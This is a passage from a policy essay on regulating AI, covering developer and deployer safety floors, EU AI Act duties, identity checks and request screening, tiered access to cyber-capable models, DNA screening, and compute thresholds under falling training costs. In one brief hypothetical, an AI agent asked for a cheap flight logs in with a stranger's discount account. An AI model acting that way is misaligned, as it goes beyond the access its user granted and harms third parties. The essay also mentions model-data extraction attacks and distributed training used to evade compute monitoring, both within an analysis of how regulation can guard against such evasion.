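With no regulation, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's safety ends up at 0.50.

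Now suppose the government sets a safety floor of 0.40 for the specialist only. The floor is below the product's current safety, but it lets the developer add nothing and leave the specialist to raise safety from 0 to 0.40. The specialist still takes part because it makes a profit of 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04. The developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.20, and safety falls to 0.40. Without the floor, the developer would have earned only 0.125 by adding nothing, because the specialist would have added only 0.25.

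The table compares this rule with some alternatives under the same assumptions.

| Floor for developer | Floor for specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A floor of 0.25 for the developer undoes the damage. A floor of 0.12 would be enough, because the developer would then earn slightly less by doing the minimum than by making its usual effort.

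With floors of 0.50 and 1.00, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. Promising each other to do this wouldn't have worked, because once the developer had done its share, the specialist would have gained by stopping early. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation. A floor of 1.00 for the specialist alone produces the same safety, but the specialist only breaks even while the developer's profit more than doubles.

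In this example, a floor for the specialist alone reduces safety only if it lies between 0.375 and 0.50. A lower floor changes nothing, and a higher one makes the product safer. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak floor will reduce safety however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. The reduction may be tiny, as in their own worked example, where a floor of 0.49 lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.49.

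The model uses no data from real companies, and it makes the doubtful assumptions that the specialist can make up for anything the developer leaves out and that the government catches every violation. A new rule for makers of recruitment software in one state is also unlikely to make a developer with thousands of customers neglect safety. That is more likely when regulated customers provide much of the developer's income, or when the developer makes a special version of its product for them. A legislature that wants to start with light rules for deployers should therefore check that developers can't use those rules as a reason to do less about safety. Even a modest duty on developers might prevent that.

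### When a deployer becomes a provider

A company can take on a provider's duties under the AI Act without building a system itself. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) lists three ways this can happen. A hotel chain, for example, could take on these duties by selling or using a recruitment tool under its own brand, by substantially modifying the tool, or by putting a system meant for something else to a high-risk use.

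Of these, giving a system a new purpose is the easiest to do by accident. A manager at the hotel chain might paste 200 cooks' CVs into a general-purpose assistant and ask for the best ten. If this counts as a new purpose, the hotel chain would have to assess the risks, test the system and write technical documentation, as the software company does for its tool. That is a heavy burden for a hotel, but there is a good reason for it, since nobody else has tested the assistant for choosing cooks.

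The Act requires the original provider to cooperate with the new provider and give it the information it needs to do this work. Developers of general-purpose models must give documentation of their models' abilities and limits to companies that build on them. A provider of a high-risk system must also give deployers instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and how to oversee it.

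However, the original provider is exempt from handing over its documentation if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service could therefore leave the hotel chain with all of a provider's duties and little of the information it needs to carry them out. The exemption is fair to a provider whose customer ignored a clear warning, but less fair if the provider advertises its assistant to personnel departments and uses the small print to forbid recruitment.

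The EU's compute test, which applies to modified models rather than the systems built on them, exempts most small companies, but it can miss a modification that uses little compute and removes a model's safeguards. When customers modify a model through the developer's service, the developer could check the results, which would be much easier than having a regulator find and inspect every customer.

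### Whether safety is a property of the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety is not a property of an AI model, because whether an output does harm depends on who uses it and how. Hiring supports their view, since a model that harmlessly ranks recipes for a cook could also rank job applicants for a hotel, which may be unlawful. No test of the model alone could distinguish the two uses. If they are right, rules about models will often fail to prevent harm, and governments should concentrate on deployers and users.

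However, deployers can't reduce every risk from general-purpose AI, as Hacker and colleagues point out. If an attacker can trick a model into revealing its training data, applications built on it can have the same weakness, and a deployer such as a hotel can't fix it. A criminal who runs a model for his own purposes is also its deployer, and he won't appoint a competent person to oversee it. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 happened before there was any deployer to regulate.

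The EU's ban on AI-generated sexual images of children, and of real people who haven't consented, divides responsibility in a way that takes account of both arguments. It has applied since 2 December 2026. According to the explanation in the amending law, a provider breaks the ban if it supplies a system intended for making such images, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and lets users foreseeably and repeatedly make them. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for that purpose, so a deployer that produces such an image by accident is not liable.

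Even here, the provider can't always judge an image by its content, because a picture doesn't show whether the person in it agreed. Under the law, systems meant for intimate images should therefore include a reliable way to collect consent.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for harms like unfair hiring, where a deployer can see the people affected and change its decision. A careful recruiter, for example, can move up a good cook who was ranked at the bottom of the list. The argument is weaker for faults that would remain even if the deployer did everything right, such as private data that the developer left in the model and a stranger could extract.

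## Rules for end users and the platforms they act through

Users cause some harms deliberately. When a user makes a sexual image of a colleague, or clones a grandson's voice to ask a pensioner for money, the software may be working as its developer and deployer intended. A government can punish the user afterwards, or it can require someone to check users before they get the tool. Unlike punishment, which applies only to people a court convicts, checks burden everyone who has to pass them.

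### Punishing the act afterwards

Existing law covers much of what people do with AI. Curl and Rozenshtein give hacking, defamation and malpractice as examples, and note that a lawyer must verify her citations whether they come from a legal database or a language model. Lying to get somebody's money is fraud whether or not the liar uses a cloned voice. Where existing law leaves a gap, legislators can create a narrow offence. For example, nearly every US state has banned sexual deepfakes of people who did not consent. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish them and requires platforms to remove them after a complaint.

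Enforcing these laws does not require general monitoring, because victims usually find out about the harm. The pensioner notices that her money has gone, and the colleague hears about the picture. The police can start from the complaint and ask a judge for one suspect's records, without seeing those of people who used the same image generator harmlessly.

The law acts after the harm, however, and a court can't make people forget a picture. It also deters only people who expect the penalty to outweigh the gain. Suppose a swindler hopes to make $20,000 from a cloned voice and faces a 2% chance of a $200,000 fine. His expected penalty is $4,000, so the crime is still profitable. If he works anonymously from a country that won't extradite him, the chance falls close to zero and the size of the fine hardly matters. No punishment will deter someone willing to die in an attack.

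AI agents create another difficulty, because the user may not have chosen the act. Reed and colleagues distinguish the goal, which the user sets, from the means, which the agent picks and may change as it works. If a user asks an agent for a cheap flight and it logs in with a stranger's discount account, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the user intended fraud. A civil claim against her would depend on whether she could have foreseen the problem and what precautions she took. A user who gave the agent her bank details and told it to do whatever it took to succeed would have a much weaker defence.

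### Identity and age checks

The simplest check beforehand is to ask users who they are. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a typical procedure. The user photographs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may also have to take a live selfie. This usually takes less than five minutes. An outside company, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that when Anthropic changed its privacy policy in June 2026, it said the new ID requirement applied only to a small group of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned.

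Identity checks are mainly useful for making penalties work, though they don't reveal what a user intends to do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that a company can revoke a verified user's access, and that the user would have to get past the check again to return. Without a check, a banned user can return by opening another email account. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) adds that a record of who used a model helps investigators after an incident, and puts the cost of commercial identity checks below $2 per user.

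A check that costs two dollars and takes five minutes is a small burden for a virologist who wants access to a special model, but a billion chatbot users would spend 83 million hours on it. Some would lose their accounts for reasons unrelated to anything they had typed. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports complaints from Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, that Anthropic suspended them after they showed identification. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. Its published grounds for a ban include opening an account from an unsupported location, which would not obviously cover someone living in New Zealand.

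Age checks have the same problem of scale, because adults have to prove that they aren't children. If 5% of a billion users were under 18, a company would have to check 950 million adults to find the 50 million minors. But the check only has to establish that a user is an adult. A verifier could confirm this without giving the chatbot company the user's name, which would prevent much of the loss of privacy. Estimating age from a face requires no documents, though it will make mistakes about people close to 18.

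### The arithmetic of screening everyone

A company can also examine what users ask for. Suppose it has a billion users, of whom one in a million is malicious, and a test that catches 99% of malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Such a test would be remarkably good. There are 1,000 malicious users, so it finds

1,000 × 0.99 = 990 offenders

and flags

999,999,000 × 0.001 = 999,999 innocent people.

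Only about one in a thousand people the test flags is an offender. The test rarely misclassifies a user, but innocent users so outnumber offenders that even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than there are offenders.

Human reviewers could check the flagged cases. At ten minutes each, one round of screening would take about 93 reviewers a year. If the company ran the test every day and made new mistakes each time, it would need about 34,000 reviewers. If reviewers cleared 99% of the innocent people flagged in one round, 10,000 would still be under suspicion.

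The result changes if the company tests only people who use a few risky capabilities, such as designing viruses or writing programs that break into computers. Suppose a million people use these capabilities, including 900 of the 1,000 malicious users. The table compares three cases, the last of which assumes a less accurate test because a vaccine researcher's questions look much more like a bioterrorist's than a schoolchild's do.

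| | Everyone | Risky capabilities only | Risky capabilities, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | 1 billion | 1 million | 1 million |
| Offenders found | 990 | 891 | 891 |
| Innocent people flagged | 999,999 | 999 | 49,955 |
| Flagged people per offender | 1,011 | 2 | 57 |
| Offenders missed | 10 | 109 | 109 |

Narrowing the test reduces false alarms a thousandfold if the test remains as accurate, and twentyfold if it doesn't, but it also misses another 99 offenders. That would be a bad tradeoff if they were planning mass murder, but a reasonable one if the narrow test covers the most dangerous capabilities and the other offenders are swindlers whom the police can pursue afterwards. All these numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true share of malicious users.

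### Checks on requests in practice

A filter that covers only a few subjects still has to check everyone's requests. Anthropic runs automated checks, called classifiers, on every request to its public Fable models, because it can't tell which ones concern hacking without examining them all. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the checks cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. At launch they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, which could still mean nearly 50 million interruptions in a billion sessions.

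The consequence of each false alarm matters as much as the number of false alarms. When Fable's checks flag a request, a weaker model usually answers it, so a student with a harmless question will usually still get a reply. A million slightly worse answers are a nuisance, but it would be intolerable for the same test to send a million mistaken reports to the police.

The loss was more serious for scientists. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% when its safeguards interfered. That drop overstates the effect on ordinary users, whose questions involve advanced chemistry much less often than those on such a test.

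Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. An update in August cut biology-related interruptions by about 85% in its tests, mainly by letting through questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Fable still passed virology, toxicology and molecular design questions to a weaker model, which made it unsuitable for professional biologists. More precise safeguards are difficult to build because legitimate and harmful research can require the same steps. For example, to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists had to isolate parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure collapse.

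Anthropic also required customers to let it keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests. Businesses objected, and Anthropic then announced an alternative that it promised would be as private as keeping no data. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* describes this alternative, in which automated checks would run on records that stay in the customer's own systems. Ordinary subscribers have much less bargaining power than those businesses did.

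### Tiered access and Claude Mythos Preview

Under *tiered access*, a company gives a risky capability only to people who apply and qualify, so other users don't have to prove anything. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, in this way, though no law required it to, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners that received the model to secure their software, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and says that more than 40 other organisations also got access.

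The early results support the decision to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and announced access for about 150 more organisations. But Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need such tools. About 200 organisations had them then, or at most one in a thousand of those in need.

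OpenAI took a broader approach a week after the Mythos announcement, offering less restricted models to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). The company wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But it released its most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, first to a limited group it had vetted. OpenAI also warned that it sees less of what users do when they reach its models through another company's platform.

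Anthropic moved closer to that approach in October, when it opened three tiers to applicants. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets these terms:

| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work | Users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to attacks | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised simulated attacks | 75 | Two weeks |
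| Specialized | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

An individual who wants the lowest tier must prove her identity and describe her security work. A small testing firm that wants the middle tier needs, among other things, a year-old business registration, two testers with recognised certificates and evidence of recent work. The US government helps review applications for the top tier. The tiers differ mostly in their safeguards rather than in the model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use, is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2.

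Tiered access burdens far fewer uninvolved users than checking everyone's identity, and it blocks less lawful use than refusing the capability to all. Its weakness is the power it gives to whoever sets the conditions. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company with access can find flaws its rivals can't, and Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Applicants need published criteria that don't exclude whole countries or favour big institutions, and the same right to reasons and an appeal as cloud customers who are refused service.

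*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would apply the same idea to AI in general. Small models for teaching would be open to everyone, while more capable ones could require registration, identity checks and monitoring. It is hard to decide which models count as "more capable". If the restricted tiers included ordinary writing and coding tools, the general public would face checks meant for specialists.

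### Suppliers who turn a plan into an act

A person who wants to make a virus needs genetic material as well as instructions. Companies that synthesise DNA to order can check both the order and the customer before they ship. Software compares the sequence with those of known pathogens, and staff look into any match. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that US guidance also recommends that the company confirm that the customer is "a legitimate member of the scientific community", and it suggests similar checks for users of dangerous AI capabilities.

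DNA screening avoids several problems of screening AI requests. The company selling the DNA examines the sequence ordered, so it doesn't have to guess from a conversation whether the customer is serious. There are also far fewer laboratories ordering DNA than people using chatbots. And the check works whether the plan came from a chatbot, a textbook or a model on the customer's own computer.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the latest American policy applies only to federally funded science and that Congress would have to act to cover other buyers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, considers the prospects for such a law fairly good, because both American parties and the industry support legal requirements. Hopkins also expects foreign companies might adopt screening to keep access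 to the American market.

Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a goal for 2030 of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers. Even that would leave a large gap for a persistent buyer. If he approached five suppliers at random, the chance that at least one did not screen would be

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

Monrad and colleagues therefore also want it to be hard for buyers to tell which suppliers might let an order through. Uncertainty deters a buyer only if a failed attempt is risky, so suppliers should report suspicious orders as well as refuse them. The goal also covers makers of benchtop machines, which let a laboratory produce DNA itself, so the check has to be in the machine.

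Marketplaces could check buyers of certain chemicals and laboratory equipment in much the same way, and some countries already make pharmacies log purchases of cold medicine. Checking every sale would bring back the problem of scale that comes with a billion users. Payment services are well placed to stop fraud because they can see money move. If a bank delays a pensioner's first large transfer to a stranger by a day, she has time to phone a relative about it. Honest customers would face the same delay, which is tolerable for rare large payments but not for everyday purchases such as groceries.

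Criminals can also hire people who don't know they are helping with a crime, such as a courier who delivers an unmarked package. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that workers on gig platforms should be able to refuse suspicious tasks without penalty and report them. This safeguard is inexpensive and relies on someone who can see the package. The Indian state of Karnataka already gives gig workers a general right to refuse tasks.

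### Number plates for AI agents

AI agents now browse websites and buy things, and a marketplace often can't tell an agent from a person. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain has proposed that agents carry identifying credentials, like the number plates on cars. The company that runs the agent could issue a signed code linked to the user's account. The marketplace would verify the signature and look more carefully at an agent buying products such as laboratory chemicals. The marketplace would not need the user's name, but investigators with a court order could get it from the company.

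The scheme would help most with accidents and careless users. A criminal would leave the plate off and have his agent operate a browser as a person would. To prevent that, shops would have to demand proof of being human from every buyer without a plate, so the rule would also subject people to checks. Limiting the demand to a short list of dangerous goods would keep the burden small. When agents recruit other agents, a sub-agent's plate might lead only to another company's software, so each plate would need to record who gave the instruction.

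### Privacy and free speech

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages. Logs of those conversations are sensitive, and much more so when linked to a passport. A woman who wants advice on leaving a violent husband may decide not to ask if she must first show identification. *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (Constantin, 2026) raises a related concern about the scans and selfies themselves, since people can't change their faces after a leak as they can a password.

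Defenders of identity checks can answer that banks have asked for the same documents for years. That comparison is fair for users who want help attacking a computer network, even with the owner's permission, but much weaker for general conversation, where the service is more like a library than a bank and hardly any users are dangerous.

Punishing users for what they publish can also restrict speech. More than half of US states ban deceptive AI-generated campaign material or require a disclaimer on it. Federal courts have blocked the laws in California and Hawaii because they were broad enough to discourage parody and satire. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that vague liability could also stop journalists from testing models for bias. A law against sexual deepfakes is easier to defend because a court decides whether the person depicted consented, rather than whether a political joke is misleading.

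### Models on the user's own machine

Checks on accounts and requests require a company between the user and the model. When users download an open-weight model and run it themselves, nobody verifies their identity, reads their requests or can close their accounts. They can also remove the model's safeguards. Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. Restricting Mythos may therefore have given defenders about a year to repair their software.

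A government could try to extend the checks to home computers by requiring software that monitors which models people run. But it would have to inspect hundreds of millions of private machines to find a few offenders, who would also be the most likely to disable the software. Bans on possessing certain models would be hard to enforce for the same reason, although prosecutors could use them against someone whose computer they had already seized.

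Laws on fraud and sexual images still apply to users, because they cover the act regardless of which computer was used. Banks can still delay transfers, and DNA synthesis companies can still refuse orders. A cyberattack may not need a supplier, so protection depends mostly on whether the victim has patched the vulnerability in time.

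## How cheaper training and open models add to the parties to be regulated

A government can regulate only a few chip makers, cloud providers and developers as long as building a dangerous model takes more computing power than most people can get. The computing power needed falls every year because developers keep finding better training methods and data. If only five companies can build a model this year, fifty may be able to build it in two years, and if one of them publishes the parameters, anyone with a few chips can run it. As more parties become able to build or run dangerous models, the government has to regulate more of them or accept that its rules miss some.

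### From 10,000 chips to three

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) studies how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. It cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Researchers call this *algorithmic progress*, although better data may account for much of it.

Suppose a training run needs 10,000 chips today. If the requirement falls by a factor of *f* each year, then after *t* years the same result in the same time needs

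10,000 ÷ *f*ᵗ chips.

The table shows this calculation for both ends of the range and for a 10-fold fall. The last column uses 16 chips because one proposed treaty, described below, would leave clusters of that size unmonitored.

| Yearly fall | Chips after one year | Chips after two years | Time until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3,333 | 1,111 | 5.9 years |
| 10-fold | 1,000 | 100 | 2.8 years |
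| 60-fold | 167 | 3 | 1.6 years |

At $40,000 per chip, including a share of the server, 10,000 chips cost $400 million. After two years at the slow rate, a developer would need about $44 million of chips, which still limits the field to companies and governments. At the fast rate, it would need about $120,000 worth, and a regulator could no longer list everyone able to do it. Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year, which would cut the $44 million to $26 million over the two years.

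### Why the estimates differ twentyfold

Barnett took the range from earlier work. The 3-fold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who studied models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data.

The 60-fold figure comes from the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans, and Barnett works there too. The method has four steps:

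1. Score the models on an index that averages ten common tests.
2. For each score level, pick out the models that reached it with less training compute than any model before them.
3. Draw a line through those models. Its slope gives the yearly fall in compute for that level.
4. Combine the slopes.

The weighted average of the slopes is roughly 60-fold a year, but the median is only 16-fold. The slopes for individual levels range from 2-fold, based on five weeks of data, to about 30,000-fold, based on less than seven months. One critic, commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, argued that such a wide spread shows the method is unreliable and that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on tests, but agreed that 3-fold was too low. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* doesn't treat 60-fold as a best guess either. It predicts about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% chance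 that the truth lies between 2-fold and 200-fold.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, and says the guess might change from one day to the next. Public data on training compute is scarce, especially for the later stages, and most tests become too easy before they can show a long-term trend. *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers a lower figure of about 3-fold from the falling prices of open-weight models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

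Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. The MIRI estimate concerns *catch-up*, meaning how quickly it gets cheaper to match what another developer has already done. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know the goal is achievable and can train on the leader's outputs. A regulator worried about dangerous abilities spreading needs the catch-up rate, so 3-fold is probably too optimistic. Ten-fold seems a sensible figure to plan with, provided the plan would still work if the true figure were several times higher or lower.

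### Training in many places and running models for longer

*Distributed training* removes the need to put all the chips in one cluster. Each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites merge their copies only occasionally. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes INTELLECT-1, a model its developers trained over the internet with one exchange every 38 minutes.

Someone trying to stay below a threshold could use such methods to split a training run among several cloud providers, and could also lengthen the gaps between exchanges to disguise the pattern. Software that analyzes power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, according to Ansari. But it is less accurate when the training is spread across providers, and nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to evade it.

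Barnett suggests that a government could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitor smaller clusters, or ask internet service providers to look for suspicious data transfers. The last option would add a new kind of gatekeeper, one that serves nearly everybody, and a skilled adversary might still hide the transfers.

A user can also get more out of a finished model by letting it work longer on each question. The model with 100 billion parameters from the first section needs half a second of one H100's time to write 1,000 tokens. If it wrote 10 million tokens while reasoning about one hard problem, it would use about 83 minutes of chip time, which costs $3.50 to rent. A threshold for training compute would not count this extra computing. Barnett notes that if dangerous results required a lot of it, only large clusters could produce them, and those are the easiest to monitor. If they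 required only a little, a government would have to monitor how people use models as well as how developers train them.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Open-weight releases give others a capability without their having to train a model. Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its overall index. The gap is longer for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026, when the leading open model in that field was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two slightly different models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

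These figures are averages over tests, and a model tuned for the tests will look closer to the frontier than it is. But even if the true gap were twice as long, a dangerous ability in a closed model would reach the public in about a year. Models that run on home computers would have it soon after. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models released a year or less before.

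The best open models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, so a small company could run one of these models on equipment that fits in a single rack. A government that wants to restrict a model has one developer to deal with before the release, but afterwards it has to deal with everyone who downloaded a copy, and it doesn't know who they are. Even when a developer keeps a model private, nobody has found a way to prove that all copies of it are gone.

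### A proposed treaty with very low limits

If the chokepoint is going to widen, a government could act before it does. The most detailed plan for doing so is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who include Barnett and are also at MIRI. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and think it could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that runs it.

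The limits on training are far below those in current law:

| Training compute | Rule | Rental cost at $2.50 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Above $1.7 million |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval, with inspectors on site | $17,000 to $1.7 million |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free | Below $17,000 |

The ban would start at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that level. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. In the middle band, a university group with a $20,000 project would have to submit its code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors. The technical body could make exceptions for medical technology, self-driving cars and other work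 it judged safe.

Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Owners could keep their property, and large data centres could stay where they are, but some smaller owners would have to move their chips and use them remotely.

The restrictions on research are the most unusual part. They cover distributed training, the manufacture of AI chips, the design of better chips, and methods that make general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing anything the technical body classed as prohibited. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations.

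### Why each lower limit brings in more owners

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because a cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They admit that enforcement gets harder as the limit falls. Alongside their judgement, the table shows how many clusters of each size could be formed for every million H100s in the world.

| Size of cluster | Clusters per million chips | How hard they are to find |
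|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | 10 | Easy |
| 10,000 chips | 100 | Probably easy |
| 1,000 chips | 1,000 | Unclear |
| 100 chips | 10,000 | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 chips | 62,500 | Challenging |

The real number of small clusters is much lower, because a few companies own most of the chips. But inspectors have to look for any clusters that might exist, including those made from smuggled chips. Missing one cluster of 16 chips would not be a disaster under the treaty's own logic. But eight such clusters, which would cost about $4 million in total, could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three months if distributed training were perfectly efficient. The treaty would count linked clusters as one, but only if inspectors discovered the link.

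Algorithmic progress would also keep pushing the limit down. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell 3-fold each year, the limit of 16 chips would have to drop to a single chip in about two and a half years to give the same protection. If it fell 10-fold each year, this would take 14 months. After that, the rule would cover ordinary gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

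This is their reason for restricting research. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the methods, so regulating researchers would affect far fewer people than regulating computer owners. But the restrictions would be severe, because a government would be supervising what scientists may study, publish and teach. The approach also might not last, because, as Barnett points out, rules for human researchers would do much less once AI systems can do the research.

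The treaty lets its director immediately lower the limits for 30 days in an emergency, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an earlier proposal for an international agency, includes a similar power to compensate for better algorithms. The limits need such a power to work, but it makes the scheme much less predictable for anyone who owns a few dozen chips. Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will for any of this.

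### The frontier moves as well

One reply is that the leading developers also benefit from better methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. A threshold that rises with the largest run would therefore cover a fairly steady number of developers, as the forecasts of model counts suggested.

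But a threshold that rises with the largest run would not keep covering the same dangers. Suppose the largest run today uses 10²⁶ FLOP and produces a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, and suppose the law covers every run that uses at least a tenth as much compute as the largest. Two years later, the largest run uses 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so the threshold is 2.5 × 10²⁶. If the compute needed to match a given model falls 3-fold each year, a developer could then match the dangerous model with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a twentieth of the threshold.

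In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner sorts policies by whether they address a *frontier target* or a *fixed-capability target*. A frontier target is whatever the most advanced developers are doing at the time, while a fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as hacking a power grid. Rules for a few large companies can keep covering the frontier indefinitely, but they become less effective at controlling a fixed capability because it gets cheaper to reach every year.

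### Large runs may keep an advantage

Another reply is that small developers gain less from new methods than the headline rates imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two innovations could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, and that both help large training runs more than small ones. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In an experiment described by Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds, a developer with 16 chips will not get the full benefit of methods that large laboratories developed for 100,000 chips.

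The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger, so the evidence is suggestive at best. It also concerns only training from scratch, and a small developer can avoid much of the disadvantage by training on a large model's answers or starting from an open-weight model.

That dependence on larger models supports the case for early action. If followers advance quickly because leaders have gone first, preventing the first expensive training run also delays the cheap copies. The yearly falls in the first table might not continue if nobody were building new models to imitate.

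### Using the delay to build defences

Toner would let most capabilities spread eventually and prepare for it. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its general availability an *adaptation buffer*. During that time, a government knows roughly what criminals will soon be able to do, so it can help hospitals and power companies fix their software, stockpile protective equipment, or expand the screening of DNA orders. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which systems exist becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

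The value of a delay depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose they fix 10% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. They would fix 34% during a four-month delay and 72% during a one-year delay. If they could fix 30% a month, they would reach 76% in four months. Tripling the speed of repairs would achieve slightly more than tripling the delay, and it wouldn't require anyone to restrict a model.

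Defenders sometimes have less time to prepare than the lag between open and closed models suggests. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. An attacker could therefore learn about a weakness from its fix, and the useful defence would be to deliver updates sooner.

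Scher and colleagues don't think defence is enough. Some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may be cheap to carry out and extremely hard to stop. Even where defenders would eventually win, AI may for a time be able to attack systems that nobody has yet repaired. Toner concedes much of this, writing that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years.

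### Early restriction or adaptation

Toner bases her objection to permanent restrictions on a thought experiment in which the uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective. The arithmetic of the 16-chip limit supports her objection, at least where research continues.

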